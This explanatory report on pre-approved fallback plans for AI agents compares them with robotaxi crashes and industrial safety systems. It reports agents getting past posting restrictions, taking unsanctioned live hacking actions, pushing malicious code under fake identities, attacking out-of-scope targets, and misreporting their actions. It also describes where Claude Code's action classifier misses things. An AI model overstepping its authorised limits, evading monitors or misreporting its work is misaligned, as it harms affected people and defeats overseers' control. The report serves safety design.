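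The most important results for the database don't depend on how good the engineer is. With one detector, the pause passes the rule for acting without asking even if the engineer would stop every needless run, and the restore fails unless the engineer would stop fewer than one needless restore in 40. Even the tired testers did better than that with dangerous commands. The engineer's judgement matters only when two of the three detectors agree, where the restore passed narrowly. At the 76% that Hossain's volunteers reached with the best display, the restore would pass by a wider margin without being any safer, because asking the engineer would be less useful.

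## Do AI agents keep to what was approved?

An approval protects the database only if the agent keeps to it. The migration plan allows pausing `customers-prod` but forbids restoring a snapshot. After several hours of work, the agent might forget the ban. It might remember the ban but decide that the engineer lifted it by typing "do whatever it takes to fix the orders". Or it might know what the plan allows but carry on after a failed check should have stopped it. These failures need different remedies. Researchers have measured how often agents or their checkers read approvals too broadly and how often agents fail to stop, but there is little data on forgetting.

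### Forgetting the limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. It published no figures on this, so it is unclear how long a run must be before the problem appears.

Long runs would produce more violations even if agents forgot nothing. An agent with a 99.9% chance of respecting a limit at each step would complete 100 steps without a violation about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Forgetting makes this worse because it raises the chance of a violation at each step as the run goes on.

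In one of OpenAI's incidents, staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model got past restrictions meant to prevent it from posting elsewhere and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The experiment was based on a public benchmark whose own instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but six later record-setting entries cite it. The model may have remembered the staff's instruction but given priority to the benchmark's, so a fallback plan should specify that it overrides any instructions the agent finds in files or on websites.

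OpenAI suspended access to the model while it worked on these problems. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result the user would not have approved. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

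OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be low-severity. However, its engineers already knew these situations, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. The "low-severity" cases included an attempt to end every process the model was allowed to end on one machine, which failed because the command timed out. The same attempt could have been serious on a machine running a shop's database. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

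The monitor reads the plan from a stored record, so the database pause doesn't depend on the agent's memory. But if the agent still has permission to restore snapshots, the ban on restoring them only works if the agent remembers it. Removing that permission would enforce the ban even if the agent forgot it.

### Reading an approval too broadly

Claude Code's approval check is aimed mainly at agents that understand the user's goal but go further than the user wanted. Anthropic describes the steps an action goes through:

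1. Built-in rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The user's own narrow rules also apply here.
2. The software allows edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
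4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it. It blocks the action only if this second look confirms the problem.

The classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion and disabling logs. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages, leaving only the agent's commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's messages to recognise consent, but it can misread them.

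Delegation makes consent harder to judge. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the main agent requests looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the work when the main agent hands it over and again when the results come back. If the second check finds a problem, the classifier only attaches a warning.

The error rates given earlier date from March 2026. The 0.4% rate for ordinary actions wrongly blocked comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The 17% rate for overreaching actions missed comes from 52 real cases, of which about nine were missed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused these 52 actions at the time or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out any overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

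More than half of those misses came from the second look, which released about five actions that the fast filter had caught. But with the fast filter alone, a well-behaved agent would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions on average, instead of 5,000.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier inferred too much from a sign of consent. For example, it might treat the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

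A fallback plan could cause the same mistake, because the plan is a sign of consent. If the plan allows an agent to pause writes "if orders are being corrupted", the agent may conclude that the company wants it to protect the orders by any means it has. If the pause fails, the agent could then see restoring the snapshot as a reasonable extension of the plan, and a classifier might label it the same way.

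Newer figures are lower but come from different tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its comparison with human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Neither test repeats the one on real overreaching actions, so 17% is still the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

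The classifier also can't stop actions that never reach it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test in which 93 actions, or 36.8% of those that changed something, were file edits of the kind allowed at step 2. It also reports a high overall miss rate. This second-hand evidence comes from deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so it reveals little about ordinary use, but the gap follows from the design. If a project folder contains a live system's configuration, editing it may do as much harm as running a command.

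*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrail models, which check the actions of other models. To isolate the problem of consent, it presents the same operation in four contexts with different authorisations. On one set of 24 pairs of cases, three configurations judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 pairs. The guardrail PolicyGuard gave no valid answer for 67 of 160 inputs. A monitor that relies on such a model therefore needs a rule for what to do when the model gives none.

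### Carrying on when it should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single detail that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A pair counts as correct only if the agent gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and guessing scores at most 25% on average.

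The tasks cover eight reasons to stop. The scores below are averages calculated from the study's results for each of its 17 models. In the last three scenarios, the agent can discover the problem only after starting work.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Send "the patient's record" without knowing which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving or deleting | 39% |
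| Conflicting requirements | Book a flight out of Paris for the day the user is travelling to Paris | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Post the user's salary details to a company chat channel | 36% |
| No suitable tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| Failure of an essential tool | One step always returns an error, and no other tool can replace it | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
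| Newly discovered risk | Clear a temporary folder that turns out to contain files marked "do not delete" | 55% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models scored below 50%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly where they should have acted and 59.1% where they should have stopped.

Conflicting evidence is the hardest scenario for the models, and it would arise at 03:10 if the database's two checks disagreed. A coded gate handles this easily because someone has already decided that both checks must find bad records. An agent without that rule would have to notice that the disagreement matters and not simply choose whichever result lets it continue.

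In the last three scenarios, 74% of failures came after a tool had shown the agent the reason to stop. The agents were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Three models tried to make a simulated bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account didn't contain enough money.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action or delivered the report and then claimed that it hadn't. Such false claims are rare, but they are another reason for a monitor to collect its own evidence.

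Agents also make the opposite mistake and stop when they should act. They failed nearly one in five of the tasks they should have carried out, although some of those failures were missed steps rather than refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should have stopped (79.0%) than when it should have acted (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap in the other direction, scoring 43.6% when it should have stopped and 91.7% when it should have acted.

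If Opus 4.7 performed the same way in an emergency, it would fail to carry out about 23 of every 100 pauses that the database needed, while the automatic detector in the earlier example misses only one in 100. In 17.8% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took no forbidden action but didn't say that it was stopping. That silence does no harm if the task was to cancel a flight, but at 03:10 it would mean that nobody learned orders were being damaged.

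Newer models are not always better at stopping. Claude and Gemini models improved across successive versions, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

The benchmark leaves out several features of real fallbacks. Only the agent changes the simulated environments, and every run begins with an empty history, so the tests don't measure forgetting. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and give no human scores for comparison. The margin of error on a model's overall score is about 5.5 percentage points either way.

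### Overreach in security tests and a cancelled release

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had gone far beyond a hacking exercise it had set them. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

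The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But some agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused what earlier ones had left online. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the count doesn't mean that agents overstep in 8% of runs.

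Explicit limits don't always keep agents to what was approved. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's simulated tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it attacked simulated targets even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, so better memory or clearer wording would not have prevented those violations. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation.

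OpenAI reports the opposite ranking in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, with Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, since AISI tested hacking tasks with the safeguards off. A general obedience score may therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing a model for its fallback plans.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's own standard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

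GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that keeping an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles was still difficult. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will investigate the cause and use the same base model for later versions, with further training to reward the right behaviour. The decision to cancel the release is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but the reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped.

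### Which plans can be left to the model?

None of these studies tests a pre-authorised fallback directly, so for now conclusions about fallback plans have to rest on related behaviour. A direct test would give an agent an approved plan, set off the trigger and measure whether the agent carried out the permitted action and nothing else. Liu and colleagues suggest future tests that would come closer to this, based on organisations' own approval rules and on environments that change during a task.

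A model can reasonably use its own judgement when acting wrongly and failing to act would both do little harm. For example, it could decide whether to retry a failed upload or save the file locally, as long as it has no permission to publish the file elsewhere. It could also choose which readings to include in a message to the engineer.

The potential harm matters more than the classifier's overall accuracy. If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 actions and the classifier misses 17% of those cases, about one in every 5,900 actions would overstep and get through. That rate may be acceptable if the result is an unnecessary retry, but not if it is a deleted database.

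Plans that restore, delete, pay or publish need enforcement from outside the agent, because a single mistake may do lasting harm. A protective action such as the database pause also needs it, even though people can reverse the action, because a model might fail to start it when needed. For all these plans, a separate monitor should run the exact command, and the agent's account should lack permission for anything the plan forbids.

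Enforcement from outside the agent works only for limits that software can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code. By a strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching built-in control. A permission rule can block a command or a file path, but it can't detect a secret inside a file, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets". It also can't enforce a rule that part of a system may read data but never write it.

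The 4.4% applies to Claude Code's own controls, and other parts of a system can enforce more. A database account without write permission would enforce the read-only rule whatever the agent did. The author of a fallback plan can also choose limits that are enforceable. For example, the database can enforce a ban on deleting records, but "Don't lose any good orders" requires judgement. If no control can enforce a limit and breaking it would do lasting harm, the action should wait for fresh approval.

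## How does an approved plan come to be wrong for the situation?

An agent can follow an approved plan exactly and still do harm because the plan doesn't suit the situation. The reviewers may never have imagined that situation. The agent may misread a situation that the plan does cover and follow the wrong branch. Or something may have changed since people approved the plan, which is called drift.

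All of this could happen to the database plan. Suppose a fraudster redirects hundreds of orders to a new address during the migration. A pause would stop staff from cancelling those orders, and no reviewer thought of that. If dummy customers mislead the checks, the machine has misread the situation. Drift has many possible sources:

| What has changed | How the database plan could fail |
|---|---|
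| The world | The shop now sells medicines, so two hours without orders could harm someone |
| The software | A new database version no longer applies the read-only command to administrators |
| The AI model | A new model converts records ten times as fast, so a ten-minute wait damages ten times as many |
| The scale of use | Orders rise from 30 to 90 a minute, and a holding queue with room for 10,000 fills in under two hours |
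| The people | Maria Olsen leaves, and the night desk wakes someone who can't help |

These causes need different remedies. Reapproving the plan every month would reveal that Olsen had left, but it wouldn't fix a check that can't recognise dummy customers. Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco illustrate the difference. In one, a car's software misread a collision, so the car moved when it should have stayed still. In the other, hundreds of cars followed a cautious rule that had worked when fewer of them needed help at once.

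### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi with nobody inside was crossing an intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which hired the engineering firm Exponent to work out what its car had done. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, which gives this sequence, timed from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian:

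| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
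| 5.8 | A fault monitor detects mismatched wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's plan for collisions had several branches. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but move to the edge of the road, out of traffic, after a side collision. The software chose a branch using its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. At that moment the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software located her beside the car instead of in front of it.

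A map error made things worse by mislabelling the edge of the lane. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the side-collision branch should have let it stay there. Because of the error, the software classified the taxi as not yet in an acceptable place to stop.

The software had also stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but Exponent found that this did not affect which branch it chose. After a collision, the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The approved plan was therefore flawed, as well as the sensing, because the plan allowed a car that might have just hit someone to drive on if the impact was on the side.

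The reviewers' imagination was also limited. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that Cruise staff called the scenario, in which one vehicle knocks a pedestrian into the path of another, an "insane hypothetical". He argues that it is quite foreseeable.

### Why the taxi should have stayed where it was

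Once the taxi had stopped, staying there would have blocked a lane for a while, but moving could have made an injured person's condition much worse. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, cites reports of a settlement of $8 million to $12 million for the pedestrian. Suppose driving off with someone under the car does $10 million of additional harm and blocking the lane costs $1,000. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in 10,000. The taxi had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible person and could no longer locate, so the software had no grounds to be that confident that no one was under the car.

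Staying still is not always safer, for example if a car has stopped on a railway crossing. The software therefore needs some evidence about its surroundings whether it stays or moves. In this case, it would have chosen correctly if it had identified the impact as being at the front. It could also have recognised the pedestrian's legs, which were visible to a camera on the left side until the taxi came to rest.

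A gate would have required less of the software. It could have kept the car still until the software had located whatever the car had hit and confirmed that the car was clear of it. The software wouldn't have needed to detect a person underneath, because the car would have stayed still if the software failed to find her. Koopman similarly recommends that a car not be allowed to move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous.

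Koopman also recommends that the taxi wait briefly for remote staff before moving. The taxi asked them for help, but it began to move a twentieth of a second after it stopped. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the public and city officials had complained about its cars blocking traffic. The published investigation doesn't confirm this. If he is right, Cruise made the plan more dangerous in a rare emergency by designing it to avoid a common nuisance.

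The fault monitor also misidentified the problem, detecting a wheel fault rather than a trapped person, but it still limited the harm. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A general limit on abnormal behaviour can therefore help in a situation that no branch of the plan covers.

Cruise paid for the investigations that supply most of the evidence, and Koopman advises readers to assume that these investigations present the company as favourably as possible. He disputes Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, pointing out that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. He and Exponent agree that an alert driver would not have driven on after the impact.

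Cruise updated its software and recalled the cars, 950 by Koopman's count. Its first crash reports had omitted the dragging. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, links the crash and that omission to the suspension of Cruise's permit, the chief executive's resignation and General Motors' decision to close the company.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. That evening the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly, and some cars waited in the road.

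Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now changing them to suit its current scale. It doesn't give the fleet's size when it wrote the rule, but its wording clearly implies a smaller one. Waymo adds that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts, so both the fleet and the emergency were larger this time.

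In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Many of the cars that drove on may have done so only after their request for help was answered, so the figure doesn't prove that they could safely have gone without an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

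According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A simple queue shows how a rule can work for years and then fail abruptly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute, each answer takes one minute, and each car drives for 20 minutes between requests. A hundred cars send about five requests a minute, and each car waits little more than a minute. If there are 800 cars, the staff still answer only 10 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 80 minutes on average. It spends 20 of those minutes driving and 60 waiting. For *N* cars, *m* answers a minute and *t*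 minutes of driving between requests, the average wait once the staff are fully occupied is

W = N/m − t

The wait stays short until the fleet reaches about 200 cars. After that, every ten extra cars add a minute. A company that had used the rule with 100 cars would have had little warning of what would happen with 800. A wider power cut has a similar effect because cars meet more dark signals and *t* becomes smaller.

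These figures are invented, because Waymo hasn't published the ones needed to calculate the real wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once.

The stops may have had other causes. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also speculated about lost communications, as well as poor management of the queue and cars rejecting the advice they received. If communications were the main problem, more staff wouldn't have helped. Waymo's account is more detailed and fits its admission that the staff were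 overwhelmed, but nobody outside the company has published data that would show which explanation is correct.

Whatever the cause, the plan needed a better option for when nobody answered a car's request, such as moving out of the intersection or taking a route without dark traffic lights. It also needed a limit on how many cars could be waiting at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. A Waymo manager said at a city hearing that the company had kept the service running so passengers could finish their trips.

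The episode also shows that a state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe when many enter it at once. One stationary car is a minor obstruction, but several at neighbouring intersections can trap an ambulance. AI agents could cause the same problem. If a company ran 50 migrations overnight and a network fault triggered all 50 fallback plans, one engineer could not investigate every page within ten minutes, and the monitors would pause 50 databases.

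Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This addressed the December problem, but cars could still get stranded in other situations. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed.

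### Approvals that accumulate

Waymo had one rule that it could revise for the whole fleet, whereas each user of AI agents may have many approvals, written on different days for different jobs. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written at least one standing rule that allowed shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

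A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share of users with a rule will tend to grow even if people write new ones at a steady rate. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming more trusting. The share also can't keep growing by a percentage point a week for long, since it would reach 100% in less than a year.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of users with a rule. If they are of all users, about 48% of all users have given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands. If they are only of users with a rule, the share of all users is about 24%.

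Even a narrow rule can come to allow more than its author intended. A rule that permits the command `make test` allows whatever that command does when it is run. If a colleague later adds a step that empties a shared test database, the unchanged rule allows that too, even though nobody has approved the new step.

Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in automatic mode, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user might leave automatic mode before delicate work to approve each command personally. An old rule for Python scripts would then let those scripts run without a prompt.

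Anthropic hasn't published how old these rules are or how many still match their authors' intentions, so the figures show that approvals are accumulating but not how much harm results. The figures also predate August 2026, when automatic mode became the default on several plans. People may write fewer new rules as a result, but the old ones remain in their files.

### How quickly a plan goes out of date

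A small model shows how drift builds up. Suppose a plan depends on *n* assumptions, and each has a probability *p* of failing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that all of them still hold after *t* months is

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

With ten assumptions and a 1% chance of failure each month, the results are:

| Months since the last check | Chance that every assumption still holds |
|---|---|
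| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 12 | 30% |

To stay at least 90% confident that nothing has changed, the owner would have to check the plan about once a month, or about every two weeks if it had 20 assumptions. The database plan is valid for only four hours, so if the team checked everything at 02:00, the chance of an assumption failing before 06:00 would be about one in 1,800. The risk becomes serious if the company reuses the same plan for every migration that year.

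The 30% figure depends heavily on the ten assumptions failing independently. A company reorganisation might change the owner, the engineer and the phone numbers all at once. If all ten assumptions could only fail together, the chance that they still held after a year would be 89%, but a failure would then remove the backups along with everything else.

In practice, some assumptions are also more likely to fail than others. Suppose nine of the ten each have a 0.1% chance of failing each month, but the last, that a named engineer is still on the night rota, has a 20% chance. After a year, the chance that all ten still hold is about 6%. If the plan is to call whoever is on the rota instead, it no longer depends on that assumption, and the chance that the rest hold is about 90%. Removing that assumption helps more than checking the other nine more often.

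Not every failed assumption makes a plan harmful. If only one in five does, the chance of a year without a serious mismatch is about 79%. But the model includes only assumptions that somebody has written down, so it can't estimate the chance of a situation that nobody imagined. It also treats the machine's readings as correct.

### What the remedies cost

An expiry date makes someone review the plan even if nobody has noticed a change. But the plan may expire just before it is needed. If the migration overruns and starts corrupting orders at 06:10, the monitor is not allowed to start a pause, because its authority ended at 06:00. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's rules for agents has a similar weakness.

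Shorter approvals aren't always better. Suppose the owner renews the plan two days late on average, and the plan can't run in the meantime. Using the same ten assumptions, and supposing that each renewal corrects everything that has changed, the plan would be both valid and up to date for this share of the time:

| Length of approval | Share of time valid and up to date |
|---|---|
| One week | 77% |
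| One month | 89% |
| Three months | 85% |
| One year | 58% |

Weekly approval does worse than monthly approval because the plan spends so much time lapsed. Frequent renewals may also become a habit, like permission prompts that people approve without reading, and a renewal that nobody reads extends the approval without correcting anything in the plan.

To avoid a gap with no valid fallback, the database plan could allow the migration agent to start a batch of records only if the plan will remain valid until after that batch is due to finish. When a plan lapses, the consequence should depend on the action. An out-of-date pause is probably still better than letting the damage spread, so permission to pause could continue for a grace period while the system warns the owner, but permission to restore a snapshot should end when the plan expires.

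Requiring re-approval after a change deals with drift more directly, but someone has to notice the change. A cloud provider may alter its software without telling its customers. If every small update required a new approval, the owner of a busy system might get several requests a day and stop reading them. Listing the changes that require re-approval is more practical. For the database, these might be a new AI model, a new version of the database software, a new owner, or a rise above 40 orders a minute.

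Scale of use belongs on such a list because growth is easy to overlook when nobody has edited the plan. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis, Koopman and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argue that robotaxi companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. In the queue example, a sensible threshold would be somewhat below 200 cars. The permits would slow a company's growth, and a regulator would have to choose the threshold without knowing how large the next emergency will be.

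A monitor can also recheck the plan's assumptions when the trigger fires. Of these remedies, only this one uses information from the emergency itself, and it would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise crash the most. Renewing Cruise's plan that morning would probably have changed nothing, because the software misread events that evening. For the database, the monitor could check that the holding queue has space and that the read-only command still blocks a test write.

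But rechecking takes time, and the checks can fail too. If a plan requires ten checks to pass and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, they would block about 10% of needed runs. The team must decide which failed checks should stop the plan and which should only add a warning to the engineer's message. The checks also shouldn't all depend on the same few people. Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation to recheck their decisions, and those requests caused the backlog.

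Drills can uncover assumptions that nobody has written down. One might show that the night desk's phone no longer accepts automated calls. Koopman recommends regular practice for people as well. Cruise had a written procedure for responding to crashes, but its staff soon abandoned it, reportedly because it required too much manual work. A drill could have revealed the problem before the crash.

Drills take staff time, and a drill on a live system can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. A drill on a copy of the system is safer but can easily miss the effects of scale, because a test in which five robotaxis request help does not show what happens when 800 do. A simulation could send 800 requests to the real remote staff at a quiet time, without putting any cars on the road. Smith calls for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and blocked roads, and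 involves local officials as well as the companies.

For a database plan that the company used all year, it would be reasonable to renew the plan every month, re-approve it immediately after any listed change, and run a full drill every three months. The monitor would repeat the quick checks each time the trigger fired. The drill should include someone who didn't write the plan and can choose the fault without telling the team.

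## How do power plants, grids and airliners divide an emergency between machines and people?

Industries where a failed fallback can kill people have long used periodic reviews, drills and outside checks. They also have written rules for when a machine acts alone and when a person takes over.

| | What acts automatically | What waits for a person | Who reviews it | When they review it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
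| Nuclear plant | Shutting down the reactor and starting emergency cooling | Most of the recovery | The national nuclear regulator | Technicians test instruments on a fixed schedule, and US operators take an operating test every year |
| Process plant | Closing valves and stopping pumps | Restarting, and switching a protection off | Assessors, including someone from outside the project team | At intervals set for each system |
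| Electricity grid | Disconnecting lines, generators or customers | Slower overloads, and restoring power | In North America, a regional reliability coordinator | At least every five years, and after each operation |
| Airliner | Choosing whether to climb or descend | Flying the manoeuvre | Aviation regulators | Mainly after incidents |

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares readings such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits. If enough independent channels, typically two out of four, show a reading beyond its limit, the system inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also start a shutdown, but the automatic shutdown doesn't require their approval.

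Shutting down a reactor makes it only partly safe because radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 200 just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems and three cores melted.

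At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor and its emergency pumps responded automatically, but the operators then made the accident worse. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained not to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

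Emergency procedures at the time mostly required operators to decide which listed accident they faced, such as a broken pipe or a leaking steam generator, and then follow the procedure for it. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure, and two simultaneous faults might not match any procedure.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to rewrite their procedures around symptoms. Operators now check a short list of safety functions in order of priority, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core is being cooled and whether the containment building is intact. If the core is too hot, they restore cooling before they know why. They still diagnose the fault, for example to find out which steam generator to isolate, but they keep checking the safety functions as they do so. The procedures also depend on measuring the right symptoms.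 The pressuriser level had been misleading, so plants added instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling.

The database pause responds to a symptom, so it stops the damage whether the cause is the migration, a software bug or an intruder. Restoring the 02:00 snapshot requires a diagnosis, because it helps only if the corruption began after 02:00. This is another reason to approve the pause in advance and leave the restore to a person.

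Symptom-based procedures can still fail to cover a situation. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1982) records a 5–0 vote to publish a proposed rule for such cases. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant's licensee depart from its licence in an emergency by taking reasonable action that is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. It applies only when no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

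Paragraph (y) of the same rule, which NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* later clarified, requires at least a licensed senior operator at an operating plant to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The plant must also report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

The rule therefore allows people to improvise, but only with fresh approval from someone qualified. Approval is available at 03:10 because US plants must keep a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running. A company whose only engineer is asleep has nobody who can give that approval.

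### Process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a logic unit and equipment such as a shut-off valve. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, treats them as a layer of protection separate from the plant's ordinary controls. For example, if an ordinary controller fails to stop filling a solvent tank at 80%, the safety system might close the inlet valve at 90%.

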